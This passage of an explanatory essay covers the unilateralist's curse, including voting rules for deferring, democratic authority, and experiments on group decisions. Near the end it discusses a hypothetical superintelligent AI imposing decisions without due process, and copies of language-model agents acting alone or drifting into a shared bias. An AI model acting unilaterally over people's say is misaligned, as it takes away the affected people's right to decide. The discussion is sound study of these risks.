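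*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that different priors do not justify naive behaviour, especially if signals are accurate. Suppose one of the fifteen scientists starts out 90% sure that the paper is good, gets a favourable signal and then learns that the other fourteen, all naive and with 75% accurate signals, have held back. The chance that the paper is good is then about one in 177,000. In a group of three where the other two held back, it would be 75%, so her prior would be enough to justify publishing.

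A better reason to discount other people's silence is that they may never have considered the question. Suppose each of the other fourteen scientists has a 10% chance of having thought about publishing, and would have followed her own signal if she had. A decisive scientist who began with even odds and has a favourable signal should put the chance that the paper is good at 59%. If each of the others has a 50% chance of having thought about it, she should put it below 3%.

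Other people's inaction is sometimes weak evidence that acting would be a mistake. The landowners who did not release wild rabbits before Thomas Austin may be an example. Inaction is also weaker evidence if the others lacked the means to act, feared the blame or all relied on the same flawed report. An optimist can easily talk herself into one of these explanations, so she should have some evidence for it before relying on it.

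### Whether rationality removes the curse

None of this refutes the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accepts Bostrom and colleagues' mathematics and does not claim to refute the curse. Its complaint about informal accounts is right, because a naive actor ignores something she could work out by reasoning alone.

Bostrom and colleagues had already made much the same point. They list this kind of reasoning, which they call meta-rationality, as one of three ways to follow the principle of conformity. They doubt that it is usually feasible, because people have limited ability to calculate and can rarely express the value of a real initiative as a single number.

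Actors cannot do the exact calculation in most real cases, but they can use a cruder version. They can ask why nobody else has taken a step that looks so attractive, and then demand stronger evidence than they would need if only they could take it. This would not get the threshold exactly right, but four actors who used 0.5 where the best threshold is 1 would still cut the chance of undertaking an initiative worth −1 from 49.9% to about 24%.

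If everyone is perfectly rational, how much of the curse remains depends on the kind of evidence they have. Very little remains when they have graded estimates with well-understood errors. In the yes-or-no example, the fifteen scientists publish 62% of the time even though only half of the papers are good, so a bias towards action remains. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* suggests that Bostrom and colleagues were therefore "too generous" in writing that the curse "is lifted" among rational actors. But Bostrom and colleagues wrote that about actors who have all reached the same estimate. For actors who cannot communicate, they say only that those who are sufficiently rational can "manage" the curse.

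A little communication would help the fifteen scientists more than perfect reasoning does. Duggan and Martinelli, citing Peter Coughlan, note that when signals are yes-or-no and everyone shares the same aims, a single straw vote lets everyone learn everything the group knows. If the scientists held one and then did what most of their signals favoured, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

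## Rules for deferring, compared

A straw vote would help the fifteen scientists only if each of them then followed the result. Under the principle of conformity, anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should show that kind of restraint. They may still act alone, but should make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. Bostrom and colleagues apply the principle to blocking as much as to acting, so a country about to cast the only veto in the Security Council has the same reason to hesitate as a scientist about to publish alone.

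Actors can follow the principle in three ways. They can share their evidence and reasoning before they decide. If they cannot confer, they can adjust their own beliefs, as rational actors do. Or they can keep their beliefs and defer only in their actions, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Sharing evidence is usually the best of these rules if the actors can manage it, but it takes time, and they may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing is itself the disputed initiative. A scientist who sends round the details of an airborne virus to ask whether she should publish them has already partly published them. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence, so a group needs a way to settle the matter without agreement. A scientist who defers in action can still believe the paper should appear and argue for it, but she doesn't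 publish it on her own.

### Four norms of deference

The simplest norm lets one person decide for the group. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest actor follows their own judgment and everyone else holds back. If the tallest actor's errors are unbiased, the group's decisions will be too. This deliberately silly rule doesn't correct the tallest actor's mistakes, and few groups would accept it, but it shows how little a group needs to agree on to remove the bias.

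A more realistic norm is to follow existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone followed them. Some customs work without legal force. For example, after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on those papers. Following existing laws and customs has the advantage of relying on many institutions that people already support, but some institutions are biased, and some fields have no institutions to rely on.

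Armstrong is more confident in institutions. He points out that they adapt to past problems, so individuals often do not need to be perfectly rational. Some institutions depend on people who refuse to defer. A market economy, for example, needs entrepreneurs to pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas probably are worthless. This works because a failed company mainly hurts its owners and investors, so the market is a poor model for an initiative whose failure would hurt everyone.

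If no suitable institution exists, actors can create a procedure, as American microbiologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research before the 1975 Asilomar conference. Bostrom and colleagues describe a majority vote. Under their rule, each actor should press for a vote among everyone able to undertake the initiative, abide by the result and encourage the others to do the same.

When actors can't find one another to hold a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor go ahead if and only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would be in favour. If everyone predicted perfectly, the result would match a real vote. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, but Bostrom and colleagues still expect the norm to help somewhat, as long as the optimists realise that they are unusually optimistic.

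Predicting the majority's view is difficult. If an actor has a favourable estimate, knows nothing about the others' views and had no prior reason to think the initiative was bad, her own estimate is evidence that most of the others are favourable too. She will therefore go ahead exactly when a naive actor would. Even when actors have good information about each other, one mistaken prediction is enough for someone to act. If five actors each independently have a 90% chance of predicting the majority correctly, the chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 is still 43%. With 98% accuracy, it is 12%.

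Bostrom and colleagues expect that a mixture of these norms would work best in practice, and that the right mixture would depend on what laws exist and how easily the actors can communicate.

### How the rules perform

The table compares five rules for a group of five actors whose errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The last column shows the average gain per initiative if the initiatives' values also follow that distribution. The maximum possible average gain is 0.40.

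| Rule | Harmful initiative undertaken (V* = −1) | Good initiative undertaken (V* = +1) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| One designated person decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.28 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.35 |
| Estimates pooled | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.36 |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.21 |

A majority vote does well because three of the five actors must make the same mistake at once. If each has a probability p = 0.159 of wrongly favouring the initiative, the chance that at least three do is

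10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.031

Under pooling, the actors average their estimates and go ahead if the average is positive. The average of five estimates has a typical error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so it is rarely wrong by more than 1. Pooling does slightly better than voting because a vote ignores how strongly each actor's evidence points one way.

Voting is also safer if one actor might be very wrong. Suppose an initiative is worth −1 and one of the five actors overestimates its value by 10. That error raises the average estimate by 2, so a group that acts on the average will go ahead 99.4% of the time. In a majority vote, the same actor has only one vote, so the group will go ahead 12.1% of the time. A group therefore has good reason to vote, or to use the median estimate instead of the average, if it does not know how large its members' errors can be.

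Both methods lose much of their advantage if the actors tend to make the same mistakes. If any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority wrongly approves an initiative worth −1 about 10.6% of the time, and pooling does so 9.8%. Both methods are still better than leaving the decision to one person, but not by much.

### A veto for everyone

In the spoiler case, where everyone must agree, the group passes up the good initiative 57.8% of the time, as often as it undertakes the harmful one when anyone may act. The average gain is 0.21 under either rule, lower than if the tallest person decided for the group.

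The same problem arises when people try to suppress dangerous information. A "heckler's veto" usually means stopping a speech by being loudly offended. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the term to a board of pre-readers, any of whom can stop a post from appearing. A pre-reader who censors a post that the rest of the board thinks is fine is acting alone, just like an author who publishes despite everyone's objections. With five pre-readers and the errors assumed above, a post worth +1 has only a 42.2% chance of appearing. The writer also suspects that people sometimes cite the curse to justify censorship when they really want to protect a group's power.

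A commenter replied that the point was already in the original paper, and that the board could avoid the problem by taking a vote. This seems right, and it doesn't weaken the case for checking drafts. The post suggests letting readers vote after publication, so that unpopular posts disappear from view. That would come too late if a post contained somebody's home address. Readers may also miss a danger that experts recognise. The experts would then have to explain their reasoning, which can look like an attempt to silence the author.

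Vetoes are not always final. One commenter noted that when a Security Council member vetoes an action, other countries can often go ahead without the Council. A board of pre-readers can also reverse its decision a year later, but if the same five people review the draft again with the same evidence, they will probably make the same mistakes.

### How large a majority

A group of five can also require two approvals, or four. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many approvals an organisation should require before it accepts a project. In their model, members share a goal but judge projects differently, and each reports only a yes or a no. In a *polyarchy*, the organisation accepts a project if any member approves it, as in a unilateralist situation. In a *hierarchy*, each level passes on only the projects it approves, so a project needs everyone's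 approval.

The best number of approvals depends partly on how much harm the bad projects would do compared with the good that the others would bring. Sah and Stiglitz express this as

β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁

where α is the share of projects that are good, z₁ is the gain from a good project and z₂ is the loss from a bad one. If β is 1 and members are equally likely to err in either direction, a simple majority is best. The larger β is, the more approvals the organisation should require.

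Suppose five actors each judge an initiative correctly 84.1% of the time, whether it is good or bad. Each approval multiplies the odds that it is good by 5.3, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. A three-to-two vote in favour therefore multiplies the odds by 5.3, and a four-to-one vote multiplies them by about 149. A simple majority is thus the best rule when β is between 0.19 and 5.3. If β is between 5.3 and 149, the group should require four approvals, and above 149 it should require all five. Letting anyone act is best only if β is below 1/149.

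Requiring four approvals lowers the chance that the group undertakes an initiative to 0.3% if the initiative is worth −1 and to 82% if it is worth +1. Missing some good initiatives is probably worth it if publishing a dangerous method could do ten times as much harm as good. Some steps are so dangerous that everyone should have a veto, but with actors this accurate, the possible harm has to be more than a hundred times the benefit.

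A larger group should require more approvals, but not in proportion to its size. If β is 10, a group of five should require four approvals, or 80%, while a group of 101 should require 52, or about 51%. A margin of three votes is equally strong evidence in either group if the errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a narrow majority in a large group is much weaker evidence.

Sah and Stiglitz also consider the effort of evaluating projects. In a five-member committee, every member studies every project. In a five-level hierarchy, a bad project usually fails at the first level, so on average about 1.2 people study it, compared with about 3.6 for a good project. Hierarchies therefore save effort if most proposals are bad, but they may take longer to decide because each level must wait for the one below.

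When members want different things, changing the voting rule can also change a group's attitude to risk, even if no member changes their mind. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) modelled such groups in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*. If everyone must agree, the organisation behaves roughly as if it valued each option as little as its least enthusiastic member does, and it becomes more averse to risk. If any member can approve a project, the organisation behaves like its most enthusiastic member and takes more risks.

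### Weitzman's three-quarters rule

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) starts from countries' differing preferences about cooling the planet with aerosols. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so countries want to "free-ride" on the efforts of others and too little gets done. Aerosols, by contrast, might cost only around $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford alone, so the country that wants the most cooling becomes a "free driver" and sets the temperature for everyone.

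In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of aerosol. Each of its citizens loses λ for every unit above that amount and 1 − λ for every unit below it. Weitzman proves that the total loss is smallest when raising the amount of aerosol takes at least a fraction λ of the votes and lowering it takes at least 1 − λ. If too much aerosol is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4, so raising the amount takes at least three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes at least one quarter.

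Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. Without any rule, the result is 10. Under the three-quarters rule, four of the five would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough. Only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, and only one would vote to return to 0, so the result is 1 unit. A simple majority would settle on 2.

Weitzman imagines a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive that penalises countries for disobeying and a court to settle disputes. He calls the proposal naive, since countries have rarely accepted binding international votes. He chose a three-quarters majority somewhat arbitrarily, and suggests that more cautious people might prefer four-fifths. The proof requires every country to have the same λ. One practical attraction is that countries don't have to agree on how to split a large bill, the problem that makes agreements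 on emissions so difficult.

Weitzman's result holds even if no one is mistaken. The country that wants 10 units may be right about what suits it, and the others still have reason to outvote it. Under the rule, a quarter of the votes can reduce a spraying programme, but no vote can undo a publication. For irreversible steps, the majority required to begin is the only protection, which is an argument for setting it higher.

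### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting norms include only the actors who could undertake the initiative. This group is often easy to identify, and its members are the ones whose restraint matters. But enthusiasts may be overrepresented in it. Suppose ten laboratories estimate the value of an initiative worth −1, and only those with positive estimates develop the means to undertake it. There is an 82.2% chance that at least one does. Unless they have since changed their minds, all the laboratories that can vote are in favour, so the vote offers no protection.

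Another possibility is to include everyone competent to judge. An expert whose errors are half the usual size would wrongly undertake an initiative worth −1 in 2.3% of cases, compared with 3.1% for a majority of five ordinary actors. But if that expert votes alongside four ordinary actors, the majority is wrong in only 1.7% of cases. Groups may also disagree about who the experts are, and the enthusiasts for a technology often know the most about it.

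There is also a moral case for including everyone affected in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour an initiative that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom think it is harmful. The initiative would pass a vote among the three, and many people would find that unfair even if the two were right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even huge groups can be wrong, because misleading evidence can lead most voters to the wrong answer on a particular question. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. Larger groups are therefore more reliable only on questions that their members tend to get right.

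Secrecy makes a wide vote harder still. Outsiders can't properly judge whether to publish the details of a virus without learning at least some of them. The scientists could instead try to predict what most outsiders would want if they knew the details, but then they would again be predicting a vote instead of holding one. A small group of outsiders who agree to keep the secret might do better, since they could judge the evidence and would not gain from publication.

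#### Actors who will not comply

Bostrom and colleagues also consider people who arguably should not have a vote. In their example, four of five nations agree to vote on cooling the planet and to accept the result. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead regardless if it likes the idea. Letting it vote seems unfair, since it would influence the others without giving up anything. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept the result.

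Excluding the fifth nation from the vote would not make the immediate decision any safer. If three approvals are needed, its vote can change the result only if it votes in favour, and in that case it will go ahead anyway. The chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 is 17.0% with or without its vote, compared with 3.1% if all five nations comply. Most of the danger comes from the fifth nation's ability to act alone, so the others would do better to change its incentives than to argue about its vote.

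Agreements within countries have a similar weakness, because each nation can still act alone. Bostrom and colleagues note that if each nation follows its own laws, the nation with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Suppose each of twenty nations holds a majority vote among five experts, and all the experts' errors are independent. Each nation has only a 3.1% chance of approving an initiative worth −1, but the chance that at least one approves it is 47%. That chance would be 96.8% if each nation relied on one expert, so good national procedures help a great deal, but they are not enough for an initiative that any nation can impose on the rest.

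#### Majorities that repeat one opinion

A large majority can be weak evidence if its members all listen to the same person. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. Counting opinions would make the guru's position look like the consensus and everyone else look like unilateralists.

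Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 89 vote as the guru does and ten dissent, and that the guru and the dissenters each independently have an 84.1% chance of being right. If the guru favours an initiative that was initially as likely to be good as harmful, it wins by 90 votes to 10. But the odds that it is harmful are more than three million to one, because the 90 votes reflect only the guru's judgment, while the ten against reflect ten separate judgments. Real dissenters are rarely this independent, but it makes sense to ask how members of a majority reached their view before deferring to them.

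A majority vote can still correct an opinion leader's mistakes when some members copy the leader. Suppose that in a very large group each member copies the leader with the same probability and otherwise follows their own judgment, which is right 84.1% of the time. The majority will overrule the leader's mistakes if the probability of copying is below about 41%, and will repeat them if it is higher.

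This creates a problem for anyone who wants to encourage deference. A group's judgment is valuable because its members have thought about the question separately, and people who feel pressure to conform may stop doing so. The commenter's answer, close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan, is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This may be hard to follow, because scientists who always lose the vote might reasonably wonder why they should keep forming their own opinions. A secret ballot, or written estimates before any discussion, would at least record what people thought before they heard from the leader.

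### Accuracy and authority

So far the reason for deferring has been that it leads to better decisions, but people also defer because they think somebody else has the right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems deal only with how often a group is correct, not with whether its procedure respects people's rights to take part.

The distinction matters most to an actor who is convinced that the group is wrong. If she defers only for accuracy, strong evidence that the voters were badly informed may give her reason to stop deferring. But if the group had the right to decide, being correct may not justify acting against it. Bostrom and colleagues allow for either attitude. Someone who judges moral rules by the effects of everyone accepting them could treat a norm of deference as a real moral rule. Others could treat it as a guide to doing good and might set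 it aside if it clearly failed.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. He calls a state legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it morally permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to conclude that they are entitled to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients do follow their doctors' advice, but doctors are permitted to treat them mainly because the patients consented, and most people never consented to their government.

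In Estlund's view, a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. It need not be acceptable to, for example, people who think their own race has a right to rule others. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

Accuracy still matters to Estlund. He argues that if people wanted only a fair procedure, they could replace elections with a coin toss, which gives everyone equal influence because no one has any. Hardly anyone would accept that. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even if it is mistaken, and a private citizen may not punish someone the jury wrongly acquitted. But the verdict has this force partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. Democratic decisions can be binding in the same way, within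 limits, even if a more accurate procedure exists.

A rule for deferring can improve accuracy without being fair. The tallest-decides norm removes the group's bias and is more accurate than a coin toss, but nobody could explain to the shorter actors why height should settle the matter.

Supporters of expert rule think Estlund gives too little weight to knowledge. Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) replies that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". It also suggests that his test is close to circular. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks numbers alone give a group the right to decide. It is less of a problem for the norms of deference, which count votes because separate judgments are evidence.

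*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a different argument, made by the philosopher Jason Brennan. He thinks rule by the well-informed is less unjust than letting everyone vote. He can defend this view by saying that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others, without claiming that expertise gives anyone a right to rule.

In unilateralist situations, Brennan's case is stronger for restricting who can act alone than for restricting who can vote. The earlier group of four careful actors and one careless one had a 36.9% chance of undertaking an initiative worth −1 when any of them could act alone. If all five vote, the chance is about 0.1%, so taking away the careless actor's vote as well would gain little. This reasoning does not extend to an electorate made up mostly of careless people.

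Even people willing to follow experts may disagree about which ones to follow. *Authority and Expertise* argues that following an expert's instructions is useful only if it is easier than weighing the reasons oneself. In a diverse society, citizens will often find that it is not easier, or will have reason to trust different experts, so no single expert has authority over everyone. This suggests that a panel on hazardous research should explain its decisions so that people who trust different experts can check them, which is difficult if the details are secret.

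*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) extends the point to AI systems that might one day predict the effects of their actions better than people can. It argues that even a technically correct decision lacks legitimacy if the system imposes it without due process. A system that made no errors would escape the unilateralist's curse, because it would never undertake a harmful initiative by mistake, but people could still object that they had no say.

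A vote among those able to act can have the same defect. If five laboratories vote three to two to release a modified organism, their decision is probably better than any one laboratory's would have been, and the two that lost have good reason to accept it. But the people who live where the organism will spread never agreed to let the laboratories decide, and they can object without claiming to know more about the release than the laboratories do.

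## Experiments on people and AI agents deciding in groups

Lewis and colleagues tested the unilateralist's curse directly, in eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary experiments with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could act had the same goal, but each had different information about whether acting would serve it. People usually acted alone more often than they should have. They tended to go ahead if their own information made acting look even slightly better than holding back, even though others might have known more.

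In one of the games, a reward is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. Kunal Baldava's *Unilateralist* (2025), a computer simulation of the game, sets out the rules. The group must open Box B if any player chooses it, and otherwise opens Box A. Each player gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes, and knows how likely the hint is to be right, from 51% to 100%. A lone player with a 60% hint for Box B should choose it. In a group, her choice matters only if nobody else had a hint strong enough to choose Box B, so she should choose it only if her hint is stronger than 60%.

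Suppose that each of N players chooses Box B only if their hint points to it and has at least a probability t of being right. The best value of t solves

t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(N − 1) = 1

The first fraction is the odds that Box B holds the reward, given a player's own hint. Those odds shrink by the second fraction for each other player who has not chosen Box B. The table gives the chance that the group opens Box B when the reward is in Box A, first with the best threshold and then with a fixed threshold of 76%.

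| Players | Best threshold | Wrongly opens Box B | Wrongly opens Box B at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 89% | 12% | 45% |
| 50 | 97% | 6% | 95% |

Baldava chose 76% to approximate the average participant's behaviour in a group of three with a reward of one cent. In his simulation, the figure rises to only 77% in a group of fifty. This is one modeller's fit to the data and a rough guide at best, but it suggests that people are about as cautious as they should be in a very small group and hardly adjust as the group grows.

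In the simulation, a one-dollar reward raises the threshold by about four percentage points, which would make three players slightly too cautious. Lewis and colleagues similarly found across their studies that reluctance to take sole responsibility reduces the curse when only a few people can act and they know that the stakes are high. Unfortunately, the curse is mildest in those cases. People at the fiftieth laboratory to acquire a dangerous method probably feel less responsible than those at the second did, even though they should be far more careful.

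### Voting as if one's vote were decisive

Experiments on voting help explain why people adjust so little. In 2000 Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published a laboratory version of the jury problem, in which each juror had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. In theory, when a conviction has to be unanimous, jurors whose signals suggest innocence should still vote to convict 31% of the time on a jury of three and 65% of the time on a jury of six. Participants did so 36% of the time on juries of three and 48% of the time on juries of six.

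The participants were clearly not voting on their own evidence alone, but they responded to the size of the jury much less than the theory predicts. That was fortunate on these juries, because if everyone followed the theory, going from three jurors to six would raise the chance of convicting an innocent defendant from 14% to 19%. At the rates the participants actually chose, it falls from about 17% to 7%.

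Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested a much simpler version of the problem in 2014. Each participant got a hint about the colour of a ball and then voted on the colour alongside two computers, with the majority deciding. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each computer voted blue only some of the time. The participant's vote could change the result only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so she should have voted blue every time, whatever her hint suggested. Most participants did not work this out, even with a lot of practice, but they did much better when they could see the computers' votes before casting their own.

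People seem much better at learning from choices they can see than from choices they have to imagine. A scientist who hears that fourteen colleagues considered publishing the same result and decided against it will probably reconsider. She is less likely to imagine those colleagues and draw the same conclusion. A confidential record of who has considered a hazardous step and decided against it might therefore help more than teaching game theory.

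### Joining a project of uncertain value

Cox (2014), in *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, studied a decision closer to undertaking an initiative, such as registering for a new course that the university will cancel if too few people sign up. In the experiment, 173 people at Ohio State University played 20 rounds each, in groups of five that changed every round. Each player saw a private number between 0 and 100. The project was worth the average of the five numbers, and joining it cost 35, 45, 55 or 65 tokens. It went ahead only if at least four players joined, and otherwise nobody paid.

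A player who thinks only about her own number will assume the other four average 50. If hers is x, she expects the project to be worth (x + 200)/5. At a cost of 55, she will join only if x is above 75, which happens a quarter of the time. But she pays only if at least three others join, and they probably joined because they saw high numbers. If everyone allows for this, the right cutoff is about 37, and players should join 63% of the time.

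Cox also ran the game in reverse, with the project going ahead only if no more than two people joined. This version resembles a unilateralist situation because a player gets the project only if most of the others hold back, which suggests that they had low numbers. At a cost of 45, a player who ignores this will join 75% of the time, compared with 37% if everyone takes it into account.

At all four costs, participants joined too rarely in the original game and too often in the reversed one. Cox suspected that they were failing to learn from the other players' choices. To test this, he ran a third version in which each player's project had its own value, so the others' choices revealed nothing about it. People joined about as often in this version as in the original, although at three of the four costs they should have joined more often in the original. They did not seem to improve much with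 practice, even though after every round they saw all five numbers and who had joined.

Cox estimated how much players ignored the link between other people's choices and what those people knew, on a scale from 0 (they took full account of it) to 1 (they ignored it completely). His estimates were 0.60 for the original game and 0.91 for the reversed one, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

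Some of the mistakes had other causes. In the version with separate values, even a player whose number was 100 could expect the project to be worth only 60, so nobody should have paid 65 for it. Some players did anyway, perhaps because the project rarely went ahead, so the decision hardly seemed to matter. When Cox let the project go ahead for anyone who joined, fewer people did this. The reversed game also lacks an important feature of the curse, because players who stay out lose nothing if the others make a bad decision.

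### Committees do better than theory predicts

If people are bad at correcting for the curse on their own, it matters whether conferring helps. In *Why Do Committees Work?*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) asked committees of three to choose the correct color, red or blue. Each member received a private signal that was right 60% of the time, sent the others a message saying red or blue, and then voted. In one version, everyone earned 35 points if the committee was right, but each member also earned 15 points for voting red, whichever color was correct.

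In theory, that bonus leads every member of a committee that decides by majority to vote red. If the other two members are going to vote blue, the third member's vote doesn't change the outcome, so she gains 15 points by voting red. The other two can reason the same way. The messages become worthless, and the committee is right half the time, compared with 65% if the members reported their signals honestly and followed the majority.

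The participants mostly told the truth, expected the others to do the same, and voted with the majority of the messages. Breitmoser and Valasek found that the committees therefore made much better use of their members' information than the theory predicts. This happened because people put too much weight on the signals and messages and greatly overestimated the chance that their own vote would be decisive, so voting honestly seemed more worthwhile than it was. Standard theory, with an allowance for random mistakes, explained about 40% of their behaviour. Adding this tendency to overreact to evidence raised the figure to 87%.

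The same tendency would be dangerous in a unilateralist situation, where a scientist who puts too much weight on her own evidence will publish too readily. On a committee, the tendency leads her to share what she knows and vote for what she believes, and the others can outvote her if she is wrong. This is a good reason to prefer an actual vote over asking each actor to correct privately for the curse. It also helps answer the worry that people will game a vote, at least when the rewards for doing so are small.

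The voting rule may matter more when the rewards are large. According to *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, most earlier research found that unanimity is a poor way to combine what members know, but it can work well if members gain personally from voting a certain way. Under majority rule, a member can vote for the option that earns them a bonus and rely on the others to make the right decision. If the other option requires everyone's vote, a single member who votes for the bonus blocks it.

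### Bidders who learned

Outside the laboratory, some people do allow for the fact that whoever is most optimistic has probably overestimated. In 2003 Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter published a study of offshore oil leases that the United States government auctioned between 1954 and 1970. They compared the companies' bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth, and concluded that the companies knew about the winner's curse and bid largely in line with the theory. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* takes evidence of this kind as a sign that people often behave "quite rationally".

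Oil companies had unusually good conditions for learning. They bid many times, found out how much oil a tract held and paid for their own mistakes. Repetition and feedback alone were probably not enough, since Cox's participants had both and hardly improved. The companies could also hire specialists, and those that kept overpaying would have had less money for the next auction.

Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous organism has few of these advantages. The leases show that professionals can learn to shade their bids, which is encouraging for industries where the same companies repeatedly face similar risks, but the leases are weak evidence about one-time decisions.

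### When people know that the step is harmful

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, examined temptation instead of honest error. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The 124 who decided alone could take €10, in which case the experimenters would gas a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let it live for about another two years. Before choosing, they watched a video of mice dying this way. Just under half (46.0%) took the money.

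The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. If even one member took the €10, all eight mice would die. Members chose at the same time, and anyone who took the money kept it whatever the others did. This time 58.6% took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the mice died.

The change in people's behaviour made little difference to the number of deaths. If group members had taken the money at the same rate as people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of people would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. Even at that rate, 53% of groups of eight would include at least one person who took the money, which was enough to kill the group's mice.

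Whether people thought their own choice would be decisive strongly affected what they did. Those who thought that all the others might refuse were much more likely to refuse themselves. About half the participants put the chance that all the others would refuse at 10% or less, but given how people actually chose, it was only about 0.2%. Fewer would probably have refused if they had known this. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of people would refuse whatever they expected the others to do.

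In a second experiment, people could take €10 or have the experimenters donate €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Again, more people took the money when one selfish choice in the group was enough to cancel the donations. People in groups became more selfish when they repeated the experiment, but people deciding alone did not. When group members chose one after another, almost nobody gave up the money once someone before them had taken it.

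These experiments differ from the unilateralist's curse because the participants knew that gassing a mouse was bad for the mouse, and better information would not have saved it. A well-meaning actor with nothing to gain has no reason to act just because somebody else probably will, since the result is the same either way. But for someone who stands to gain €10, holding back can seem not worth losing the money when it is unlikely to change the outcome. Many real actors have something to gain, so they face both this temptation and the curse. A scientist who thinks a paper is slightly harmful but wants credit for it has a motive to believe that a rival is about to publish.

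The mice came from laboratories that had bred them for research and no longer needed them. Participants learned after the experiment that all the mice would have died without it.

### Groups of AI agents

Nobody seems to have published a version of the two-box game played by AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions instead of only answering questions. Existing experiments do show how far copies of one model behave like separate actors, which matters because the curse is weaker when actors tend to make the same mistakes. Copies share all their training, so one might expect a thousand of them to behave like a single actor.

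Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, give reason to doubt this. They placed 1,000 copies of a small language model, mistral:7b, in a simulated social network. Each copy learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. They also tested a single copy in many situations, asking it the same question 200 times in each. When one of three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the model shared it 82% of the time. Its answers to the same question varied because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

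This kind of variation can produce the curse even among perfect copies. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. But if 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of going ahead with an action that any one of them can take for everybody, at least one will almost certainly do so. If each copy's chance is 0.1%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is still 63%.

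Mistakes that come from training differ from random ones because all copies of a model can share them. If a model misjudges 1% of decisions and all its copies misjudge the same ones, a group of 1,000 copies will make a mistake 1% of the time, just as one copy would. A vote among the copies works well against random variation, since hundreds of them would have to go wrong at once, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. Anyone who relies on many copies to check one another needs to know which kind of error is more common, and this probably varies from task to task.

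Agents that can see one another are harder to predict. An agent that followed ten accounts, two of which had shared a post, almost never shared it, but one that followed 100 accounts, 20 of which had shared it, did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On a network where most agents had only a few contacts, the post about guns spread from about 1.6% of the agents to 73%. A developer who tested the model only in small groups could easily have missed this. However, Baumann and Starnini had told the agents to maximise engagement, so none was trying to judge whether sharing would do any good. Imitation also matters less for a single irreversible step, because the first agent to act settles the outcome, though it could matter a great deal over a series of such steps if each one makes the next more likely.

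Conversation can also create a shared bias that no single copy had. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. The agents remember their recent rounds, and after many pairings the whole population usually settles on one word. Flint and colleagues measured how four language models respond in this game, then used the results to simulate populations of different sizes, each made up of copies of one model.

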